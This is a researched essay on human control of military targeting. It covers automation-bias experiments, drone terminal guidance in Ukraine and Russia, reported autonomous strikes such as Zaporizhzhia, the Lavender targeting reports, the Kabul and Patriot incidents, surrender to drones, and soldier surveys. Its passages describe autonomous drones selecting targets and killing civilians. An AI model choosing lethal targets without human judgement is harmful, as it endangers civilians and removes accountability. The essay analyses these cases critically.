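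According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust worse, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best got people to think critically about the machine's answer and check it themselves. The heatmap in the Ethical AI Demonstrator will therefore help only if it prompts the analyst to re-examine the picture critically rather than merely reassuring her.

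Every participant in the drone mission and the aircraft task gave their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and many still gave way to it. No group saw the advice first, so these experiments cannot show whether people who did would give way even more. Holbrook and colleagues point to work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which measures that make people reason before they rely on a machine reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a task without the danger of combat. Armies could, for example, require a pause for thought before the advice appears, or show it only on request.

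Asking for the analyst's judgment first also leaves a record. If she enters "truck" and changes it to "launcher" after seeing the software's mark, her army can count how often the software changes her mind and how often those changes are correct.

**Seeding known errors**, or planting some wrong marks among the real ones, might keep analysts alert, but none of the experiments here tried it and the support is only indirect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

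Planting known errors in analysts' work would at least show how well they check, provided that the army planted enough of them and made sure nobody could attack the planted targets. Suppose a brigade plants ten drilling trucks wrongly marked as targets, and an analyst lets one through. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her true miss rate would run from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If she let through ten of 100, it would run from about 5 to 18 per cent. Judging her on a single shift would be unfair, so the results are more useful for judging the display and the workload.

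More time helps only if people have something left to examine. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so we cannot tell which mattered. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues set out to test whether people in a hurry rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. Their participants matched missiles to missions, with tighter time requirements towards the end.

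In Holbrook and colleagues' drone mission, by contrast, the last image stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. That did not protect people from bad advice, because the symbol they needed was no longer visible. An extra minute is much more useful to the analyst while the drone's camera is still on the vehicle than with a frozen picture and a label, because somebody may come out of the house or unfold the mast.

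These experiments give no figure for **the number of drones per operator**. Participants in the mission, the aircraft task and the factory dealt with one case at a time and had no second screen to watch. Arithmetic can show when an analyst with eight drones runs out of time, but not how much her judgment worsens before then.

### Software that plans the attack

When a decision aid proposes a whole plan, the person has more to check than when it only supplies a label. Mary Cummings, an engineer who later did research at MIT on time pressure in strike planning, worked on an early case, the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect to a new target in flight. A test of a simple mock-up suggested that the aid could produce automation bias and that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. Cummings considered it as important to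 find out which parts of the job designers should not automate as which parts they should.

In a later paper, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warned that decision-support systems are especially prone to ethical pitfalls involving responsibility, and asked designers to take these into account when designing interfaces. The paper long predates current AI, but controllers still have to answer for plans they may not have had time to examine.

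The US Air Force tested AI planning aids in exercises in 2025. The service wants to plan faster, so it has an interest in a favourable result. A quick and workable plan also does not show that an officer would have noticed a bad one. An exercise can test that only if the organisers slip flawed plans among the good ones and count how many of the flawed ones the officers approve.

Current AI could also change the problem because it can discuss its advice with the user. These laboratory studies hardly tested this, since their advice was scripted, even in the 2025 study of cadets. Holbrook and colleagues' robot could say that it disagreed, but it could not discuss the picture, answer the analyst's doubts or generate a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

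### Fear, killing and orders

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and Holbrook and colleagues admit that their task was not particularly stressful. They suspect that real stress would make people trust a machine more. But the crew of the Vincennes were under extreme stress when they rejected their system's information, so fear may either raise or lower people's trust in a machine.

The experiments also involved no real killing. Participants in the drone mission were reluctant to fire even in a simulation, and they could withdraw without consequences. In the valley, the commander knows that the launcher may bring down four helicopters if she holds back. A soldier with friends on board could be far more willing to accept the label "launcher" than a student who wants to avoid a simulated massacre.

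The participants also decided alone and did not have to explain themselves to a superior. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's standing procedures could require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior officers rather than with the operator's psychology, and the researchers suggest studying this with whole teams. An ordinary experiment's records would not distinguish between these two causes. An analyst may recognise the drill and still pass the truck on as a launcher because her captain has complained about her rejections twice that week. A better display would not prevent this, since she has already seen the drill.

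## What the use of drones in war has shown

Soldiers at war face the fear, orders and real killing that the experiments left out. But researchers do not randomly give soldiers at the front good or bad advice and compare the results, and most of what outsiders know about a drone attack comes from the attackers or the side they hit.

The source of each claim therefore matters. Official investigators can question the crew and read the logs, but an army that investigates itself may be lenient. Journalists and outside experts can examine wreckage and interview survivors, but they seldom see the logs. Developers and combatants often know the most, but developers want to sell their weapons and combatants want to discredit their enemies.

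### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

A pilot who steers a cheap attack drone through video goggles often loses the radio link just before the drone hits. The enemy puts jammers near whatever it wants to protect, and trees or houses can block the signal when the drone dives behind them. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link. The pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers towards it. While the link holds, the pilot can still pull the drone away. If the link fails, the drone flies on, and marking the vehicle was the last decision a human made.

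Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a BFBS Forces News report that this phase spans the final several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is not very different from a shell's flight time. From two kilometres it would need 72 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up or a crew to climb out with their hands raised.

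According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say that operators choose the target for their Tyuvik drone. The drone can then, they say, find its way using stored maps and image recognition, without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot.

Nobody outside the two armies knows how many such drones they use. In November 2024 a Ukrainian developer told The Christian Science Monitor that it had sold more than 15,000 units of its guidance software and delivered over 10,000 of them. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the research institute CSIS, estimated that about 10,000 Ukrainian drones, or 0.5 per cent, had such guidance, but cautioned that the true figure might be much higher. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million,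 to have it. No public count shows whether Ukraine met that goal. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

Terminal guidance reportedly raises hit rates sharply. The Decoder, summarising a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, gives rates of 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. Breaking Defense reports a smaller improvement, by a factor of three or four. All these figures come from people who use or sell the drones. They are also hard to check because the software takes over when the link fails, which also cuts off the pilot's picture. The developer who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor admitted that jamming often made it impossible to confirm a strike by eye. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones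 have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that the drones could not reliably hit moving targets, so the best rates may come mainly from parked vehicles.

Even an accurate hit rate measures only how often drones hit what their pilots marked. If pilots launch 100 drones and mark the wrong vehicle ten times, they will hit one or two of those wrong vehicles at a hit rate of 15 per cent, and seven or eight at 75 per cent. The share of mistakes among the hits stays the same, but an army that launches as many drones as before will kill five times as many people by mistake. The pilot's judgement before marking matters more than it used to, because jamming no longer stops most drones, whether the pilot marked the right target or the wrong one.

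### Weapons that select their own targets

The first famous case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, in which government-aligned forces had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among weapons that had "hunted down" these troops, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Newspapers reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot. The panel had shown that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it did not document a particular death or a particular attack in which one had selected its own target. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy. It also had a reputation to protect, and it answered the reports by saying that an operator has to approve each attack.

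The claim that the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, can find and hit targets by itself rests mostly on statements by its maker, ZALA. Analysts who examined wreckage found an Nvidia computer that could run image recognition. Some Russian videos show a frame closing on a vehicle with a message that the target is locked, but the same frame would appear if an operator had picked the vehicle and left the final approach to the software. Nobody has publicly shown that a Lancet attacked something its operator had not chosen.

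Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a bolder claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar went into "Terminator mode", cut their own radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without a human taking part in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it has no weapons that can select and attack targets without a person. The claim is very weak evidence because drones without a link send back no video, so unless something else was filming, the people who launched them could hardly know whom they had hit.

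Ukraine's official position is also hard to reconcile with what analysts report about the Hornet, a longer-range drone that attacks Russian supply lorries. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and have software direct them onto military targets as they find them. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports him as saying that developers trained the system on thousands of hours of film of Russian equipment. Brown's description does not make clear whether a person can see or veto the choice of target. If nobody can, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the description that the experts in Geneva adopted in September, since its users specify only a class of targets. At 120 kilometres an hour, it would also reach an area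 100 miles away about 80 minutes after the last human decision.

The best-documented case so far is an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station, and its software selected a target on the final approach. Investigators think engineers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

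Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also reports that the drone was guided entirely by artificial intelligence. Both rely on the same New York Times article, as does The Insider, so the three reports count as one source. The newspaper's evidence came mostly from Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined wreckage. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the drone's computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module costing a few hundred dollars. This supports the story but doesn't show how the drone used the module.

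The module's memory provided better evidence. Its data was unencrypted, as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports, and investigators say the memory held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system was to recognise and attack. This is closer to a record of the designers' intentions than anything produced for Libya or Chasiv Yar.

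It also makes the headline look too simple. People chose to attack the petrol station and trained the software to look for propane tanks. The software only had to find a tank there, and the three died because the drone hit the wrong thing on the way. The worst decision may well have been to attack a petrol station in a city, and no improvement in image recognition would have corrected that.

Russia continued to use such weapons on 2 December, when it attacked Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the firm Molfar, which found that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. According to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that when jamming keeps drones from identifying their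 targets, some keep searching for as long as they have fuel, and other versions may strike without a precise identification. Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, but if he is right, these drones do the opposite of what the American directive requires, which is to break off or ask an operator when an attack cannot go as intended.

Rob Lee, an American analyst, agrees that Russia uses artificial intelligence in strikes on both cities but says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, as UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or the troops who launched it.

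### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The dispute in Gaza is about software reportedly used to identify suspected militants, not to steer weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

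The officers said that staff had checked several hundred of the marks by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Other software reported when a marked man had gone home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family. Two officers said the army at times allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

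At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If one in ten was marked wrongly, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. A 20-second check that the target was male would catch hardly any of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked would also be men.

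The Israeli army denied the central claim, stating that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of law and of army orders.

The officers spoke against the interest of the army they had served in, which could punish them, and they corroborated one another on the main points, so their account is hard to dismiss. But they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claim that examinations took 20 seconds. Their account and the army's also conflict less than they seem to. A database that compares sources can also produce a score, and officers can spend 20 seconds on an independent examination that the army's rules require. Time stamps on the approvals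 would show how long the examinations took, but Israel has not published any.

Lavender reportedly supplied names mostly for ordinary air strikes, some of them with unguided bombs, but the same arrangement could be used with any weapon, including drones. Officers who approved Lavender targets were in the loop by every formal test. If the interviews are accurate, though, they relied too heavily on the system's recommendations, as laboratory work on automation bias suggests people might.

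### Eight hours in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

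People, not software, identified Ahmadi as a target. Intelligence had warned of a white Toyota Corolla, and for about eight hours they watched him drive one round the city. They found his stops suspicious and mistook the containers of water he loaded for explosives. The Pentagon at first claimed to have prevented an imminent attack. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews.

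General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led the official inquiry and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. This is the most reliable of the cases because the official inquiry and the newspaper's investigation agree on the basic facts.

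The Kabul strike is evidence that having a person in the loop is not enough. The crew had eight hours, compared with 13 seconds for the analyst in the village, but used them to collect support for one idea. The operation failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition with no automation in the targeting, because nobody acted differently even though the supposed explosives were water. Said recommended assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view before a strike. Software could also have helped by marking the child on the screen.

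The case also weakens the idea that only machines create a responsibility gap. People had made every decision and an inquiry had found out how, but in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

Operators with live video may also attack civilians on purpose. In May 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Russian drone crews had committed the crime against humanity of murder in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The crews had watched civilians on foot, on bicycles and in cars and deliberately attacked them, killing nearly 150. Russia denies attacking civilians. These pilots judged each person individually, much as Heyns demands, and used the close view to hunt people. Human control of targeting prevents such crimes only if someone also restrains the operators.

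### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shows how supervision can fail when a machine does the classifying. Its accidents in the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, mentioned earlier as a case of too much trust, killed three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to act. They fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so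 they could not easily check with anyone else.

On 2 April another Patriot battery killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In his book *Army of None*, the former soldier Paul Scharre describes how a command post ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough for the system to fire.

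A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the largely automatic operating procedure and the army's training of crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With thousands of friendly flights for each hostile missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to kill someone. The same arithmetic applies to the launcher marks in the valley.

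The Patriot crews knew their system far better than most drone pilots will know a recognition program that changes every few weeks. But they were inside the danger zone and thought they would die if they waited. Losing an uncrewed drone does not justify such haste, so an army that still gives its drone crews only seconds to decide does so by choice.

### Surrendering to a drone

To surrender, a soldier has usually needed an enemy close enough to see his hands. But in February 1991, Iraqi soldiers on the Kuwaiti island of Faylaka surrendered to an unarmed American drone. They had learned that shells from a battleship followed its buzzing, and they waved white cloth at its camera.

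Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. This protection applies even when no enemy soldier is physically present. It covers soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender and those whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Knowingly killing such a person is a war crime.

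Some soldiers have doubted whether the rule can work from the air. In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender, and a military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft. The crew killed the men, according to an army log that WikiLeaks later published. The advice was bad because Article 41 makes surrender depend on what the soldier clearly expresses. Its last paragraph requires captors who cannot take their prisoners away to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety, so a crew that cannot take prisoners can still respect a surrender by holding its fire.

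Ukraine has tried to make surrender to drones routine. In late 2022 its military published instructions for Russian soldiers, who could arrange to meet a drone through a hotline called "I Want to Live". A soldier was to raise his hands and follow the drone, or wait for another if its battery ran low.

The best-known surrender to a drone was not arranged in advance. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Ukrainian drone crew was dropping grenades into a trench where a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, was the last man still able to move. He looked up at the drone and pleaded with gestures. The law would have allowed the crew to kill him as long as his meaning was unclear, but they stopped and dropped a note telling him to surrender and follow the drone. He read it, signalled that he agreed, and followed the drone across open ground to a Ukrainian trench. The Ukrainians say Russian artillery fired at him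 on the way. The brigade released the video, and reporters from The Wall Street Journal later interviewed the crew and Anitin, who was by then a prisoner and not fully free to speak.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed to have captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. After one robot had exploded at their dugout and another was approaching, the men inside surrendered by holding up a handwritten cardboard sign. This is a combatant's claim, backed by the brigade's own video.

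In each case somebody at the other end interpreted a gesture, replied to it and waited. Software that was to do the same would have to cope with scenes like these:

| What the camera shows | It may mean | It may also mean | How a crew could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man raises both arms | He surrenders | He is shielding his face or about to throw something | Back off and see whether he keeps them up |
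| A man lies still beside a rifle | Wounds have put him out of the fight | He is hiding or lying in ambush | Look for blood and breathing, perhaps with a thermal camera |
| A man walks towards the drone's own lines | He is following instructions | He is attacking | Move the drone aside and see whether he follows |
| One of four men waves a cloth | All four surrender | Only he does, and the others will fight on | Watch the other three |

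A program can already detect raised arms in a clear picture. An army could program its drones to break off an attack whenever this happens, but it would have to accept that some soldiers would raise their arms at every drone and then go on fighting. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime, but a soldier might raise his arms only to make the drone leave. A wounded soldier, already a hard case for Sparrow, makes no sign, so somebody has to keep watching him and perhaps know what happened a minute earlier.

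Whether a soldier can surrender to a drone depends as much on the type of drone as on its software. The drone Anitin surrendered to could hover, drop a note and fly home. A drone that explodes on impact can spare a soldier only by crashing somewhere else, and once the link is lost in the last 500 metres, nobody can divert it. A soldier who raises his hands after the pilot has marked him is as clearly hors de combat as Anitin was, but he will probably die. None of the published accounts of the Hornet or the Zaporizhzhia drone mentions any function for recognising surrender. Such a function is relevant even to weapons that attack lorries or fuel tanks, because lorries have drivers.

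### What secrecy hides

How a drone crew treats a soldier who tries to surrender shows whether it respects the enemy, which is the question philosophers have raised, but armies release only the videos that reflect well on them. A unit that killed a man with his hands up has no reason to publish the video, and often the only other witness is dead. So nobody can say how many soldiers have tried to surrender to drones or what share of them lived.

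Public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack, as Anews notes. From the ground, a drone steered by a pilot looks the same as one that steers itself. Human Rights Watch and its partners noted before the November conference that reports of autonomous weapons in use are growing. Nobody outside the armies can tell how much of that growth comes from greater use of the weapons and how much comes from more developers claiming autonomy because it is good for business.

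Small Wars Journal observes that drones that work without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so an army could not reconstruct such an attack even if it wanted to. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia was informative because the makers had left the memory unencrypted, which they can easily change. The Kabul inquiry had hours of recorded video, and The New York Times could send reporters to the courtyard and talk to the family. Video and visits by reporters are both unlikely when a drone kills a lorry driver at night 100 miles behind the front.

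Armies have good reasons to hide some information about how they select targets. An enemy who learned the score threshold or the list of recognisable vehicles could paint his lorries to avoid being recognised. But no army in these wars has published how many seconds an officer spent on each approval last year, how many proposed targets the officers refused, or how often a crew broke off an attack because someone had raised his hands. It is harder to see how those numbers would help an enemy.

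## What soldiers and drone crews report

Armies rarely publish how their crews approve or refuse attacks, but researchers can ask soldiers what they think of the weapons, and doctors can count how many drone operators fall ill. The findings can show which parts of the work soldiers want to keep and what strain comes with keeping them. They don't measure dignity directly, because a soldier may be content in a job that leaves her nothing to decide, and one who loses sleep over every strike may be using her judgement fully.

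### Australian cadets and armed robots

Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. They stated how willing they would be to go on a combat mission in a team with robots, described at four levels of independence.

Only 3.3 per cent of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling if a human operator controlled every function, rising to 6 per cent if the robot performed some programmed functions by itself. Support dropped sharply once the robot could use force in set areas according to programmed rules, though 51.7 per cent were still at least somewhat willing. With a fully autonomous weapon, the unwilling made up 41.9 per cent of the navy's trainees, 48.2 per cent of the army's and 50 per cent of the air force's. Galliott and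 Wyatt say a majority were unwilling, but weighting the three figures by group size gives about 47 per cent.

Many of the cadets may simply have feared that the robot would shoot the wrong people, including the cadets themselves. More than 86 per cent rated accurate targeting an important concern, 83 per cent safety and 75.5 per cent the loss of human control, but only 59.4 per cent accountability. The risk they most often dismissed as unimportant was that the weapons would conflict with the values of their service.

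The cadets' answers about the enemy are more troubling for soldierly dignity. Between 83 and 89 per cent considered it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same about harm to enemy combatants. The law doesn't require soldiers to spare an enemy who is still fighting, so the cadets were not rejecting the law. But philosophers who want enemies to respect each other would find little support among them. Galliott and Wyatt recommend more training in ethics.

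### What American officers trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested which features of a military technology change officers' trust in it. In October 2023 he gave senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine scenarios each in which the American army uses a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied randomly in nine respects, including purpose, precision, autonomy and the number of deaths. An earlier account of what appears to be the same survey, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says they do not represent the American military as a whole.

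Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means neither trust nor distrust.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision tested | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Protects the fewest soldiers | 0.58 |
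| Causes the most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Respondents trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or fully manual operation. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, yet fully autonomous systems as a group scored slightly above neutral. Of the features in the table, only the highest number of civilian deaths pushed the average into distrust.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The recogniser in the valley was about that accurate, and most of its marks were still wrong. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Protecting comrades clearly raises acceptance, but the civilians who would be harmed in this case never agreed to the exchange.

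Officers also trusted technology more when it was subject to international regulation. Lushenko had expected this, partly because such oversight might spread the blame for unintended deaths. If that is the reason, soldiers may welcome a rule because it leaves them less to answer for, and that kind of accountability does not support their standing.

Lushenko uses "trust" to mean a decision to use a technology because one expects it to work reliably, so the survey does not measure whether officers think it is right to use it. Officers may also have to use technologies they do not trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve such weapons without trusting them. An officer who does so has formal control but approves a judgement she does not share.

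In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 American university students training as officers. They trusted the technology more than senior officers did and tolerated more mistaken identifications, especially if it helped the mission. The West Point cadets who checked aircraft against a machine's advice were warier, so these results don't establish a single view among young officers.

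### Finland and Estonia

Most debate about soldiers and autonomous weapons concerns people who command machines, but *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* also considers people who might have to obey one. Between 2023 and 2025, Turunen and Keinonen asked 134 officers on Finland's general staff course whether an advanced AI could run a precisely limited operation by itself, including giving orders to soldiers.

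Many officers said that a human must decide on lethal force and be accountable for it. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Others thought that where there is practically no alternative, AI could issue the order as well as a person. That seems true of an order to take cover. It seems less true of an order to cross a field, because a soldier can ask her captain why he is sending her, and he has to live with having sent her.

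Few of the officers wanted a narrow role for AI, and by autumn 2025 most thought the armed forces should use it as widely as possible. They argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers accept demanding uses of AI if a human stays "on the loop". But in many of the comments they report, officers demand that humans have the last word, and a human on the loop, who can only stop an attack, does not have it in the same sense. In the survey, the officers were also told to assume that the law posed no obstacle and that other NATO states had accepted similar solutions, which made it easier to agree.

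*An Analysis of Factors That Impact the Will of Officers and Cadets* (Saremat, 2024) reports a survey in Estonia about unmanned ground robots. The 344 respondents were just under half of the people approached. Perceived usefulness, age, trust in technology and ease of use together explained 48 per cent of the variation in their willingness to use the robots. An army could therefore probably make its soldiers more willing to use them by simplifying the controls, without giving soldiers more say over the use of force.

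Pekarev (2024), in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, draws on 2021 interviews with Estonian military personnel about ground vehicles and the step to autonomous weapons. The interviews predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev writes that by 2024 people had firmly accepted AI-powered drones as part of conventional war, so the interviews may be a poor guide to what the same soldiers think now.

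The most consistent findings across the surveys are that soldiers accept autonomous weapons more readily if people keep a part in the decision and if the weapons protect their comrades. Protection also matters to civilians. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 American survey in which opposition fell from 48 to 27 per cent if autonomous weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. Clear accountability also matters to soldiers, but the Australian cadets gave it less weight than accuracy.

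None of these surveys was designed to sample soldiers who had used autonomous weapons in combat. The cadets and officers were mostly predicting how they would feel, and someone who says in a questionnaire that she would welcome a robot beside her may change her mind after it has fired on a civilian.

### A general's case for autonomy

Officers who favour autonomy argue mainly on operational grounds. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, draws on his time commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi army had placed air-defence weapons beside legally protected sites, so Deptula had his crews attack the weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do much less damage to their surroundings.

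He expects autonomous weapons to make such precision more common. Like Arkin, he values the fact that software feels no fear or rage, and he adds that an uncrewed aircraft can circle for a long time before anyone has to act. Cheap uncrewed aircraft could also make up for the shrinking number of American combat aircraft, deter an attack and keep crews out of danger if deterrence fails. He thinks giving up the technology would risk defeat, since Russia and China are developing it anyway.

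The argument about crews and rivals is serious, particularly for a country that expects to be outnumbered. But his own example supports the case for human judgement. A commander understood the enemy's trick and thought of using a bomb without explosive, an option software would have offered only if someone had already included it.

Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon can consistently select the wrong target, such as a drilling truck. He praises the weapons both for speeding up attacks and for allowing all the time a decision needs. An army can have both abilities, but it has to choose between them in any one attack.

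Lushenko counts Deptula among those who think moral concerns should hardly affect whether the military adopts such weapons. That is a little unfair, because Deptula claims these weapons could apply force more ethically than any other means. But Deptula judges them by who wins and who dies. He says designers can build in suitable levels of human oversight but doesn't say what the person overseeing the weapon should still have to decide.

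### Illness among remote crews

The largest body of evidence on people who have fought with drones is medical and concerns American Predator and Reaper crews. They flew the aircraft from ground stations, usually far from the fighting, and chose or confirmed the targets themselves.

In *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The records covered October 2003 to December 2011. Each year, about 25 in 1,000 drone pilots received a new mental health diagnosis or counselling, compared with about 16 in 1,000 of the other pilots. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier problems, Otto and Webber found that the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other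 pilots, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. They concluded that the two groups had similar risks of mental health problems, including post-traumatic stress disorder.

Medical records miss people who hide their symptoms, and a pilot who admits to symptoms may lose permission to fly. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, therefore used a questionnaire. Of 1,084 operators, 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. This was higher than the rate of under 1 per cent in medical records, but lower than the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for military personnel returning from deployment.

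Killing from a distance does affect crews, but these studies do not show that it makes them sicker than other aircrew. Much of their strain also comes from ordinary working conditions. In December 2011, The New York Times reported on an Air Force study that had found high operational stress in 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 48 per cent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The Air Force mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes.

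### Watching a person before the strike

Rates of post-traumatic stress don't measure some of what crews describe. *Moral injury* is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral convictions, and a person can suffer it without having been in danger. Enemark points out that armed drones let people kill from far away while observing the target closely. Seeing the target's humanity on camera can weaken an operator's moral willingness to kill. But colleagues and commanders may be watching the same video, which puts pressure on the operator to go ahead.

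In 2012 Colonel D. Scott Brenton, who flew Reapers over Afghanistan from a base near Syracuse, New York, told The New York Times that he saw mothers and fathers with their children, and children playing football. He said he felt no emotional attachment to the enemy and carried out his duty. In the same article, Colonel Hernando Ortega, an Air Force doctor who had helped study the crews' stress, said that they watch a man do bad things and then ordinary things. He said some of this may remind them of their own lives, which can make it harder to fire. A drone crew may follow someone for weeks, far longer than the few seconds for which Orwell saw the man holding up his trousers.

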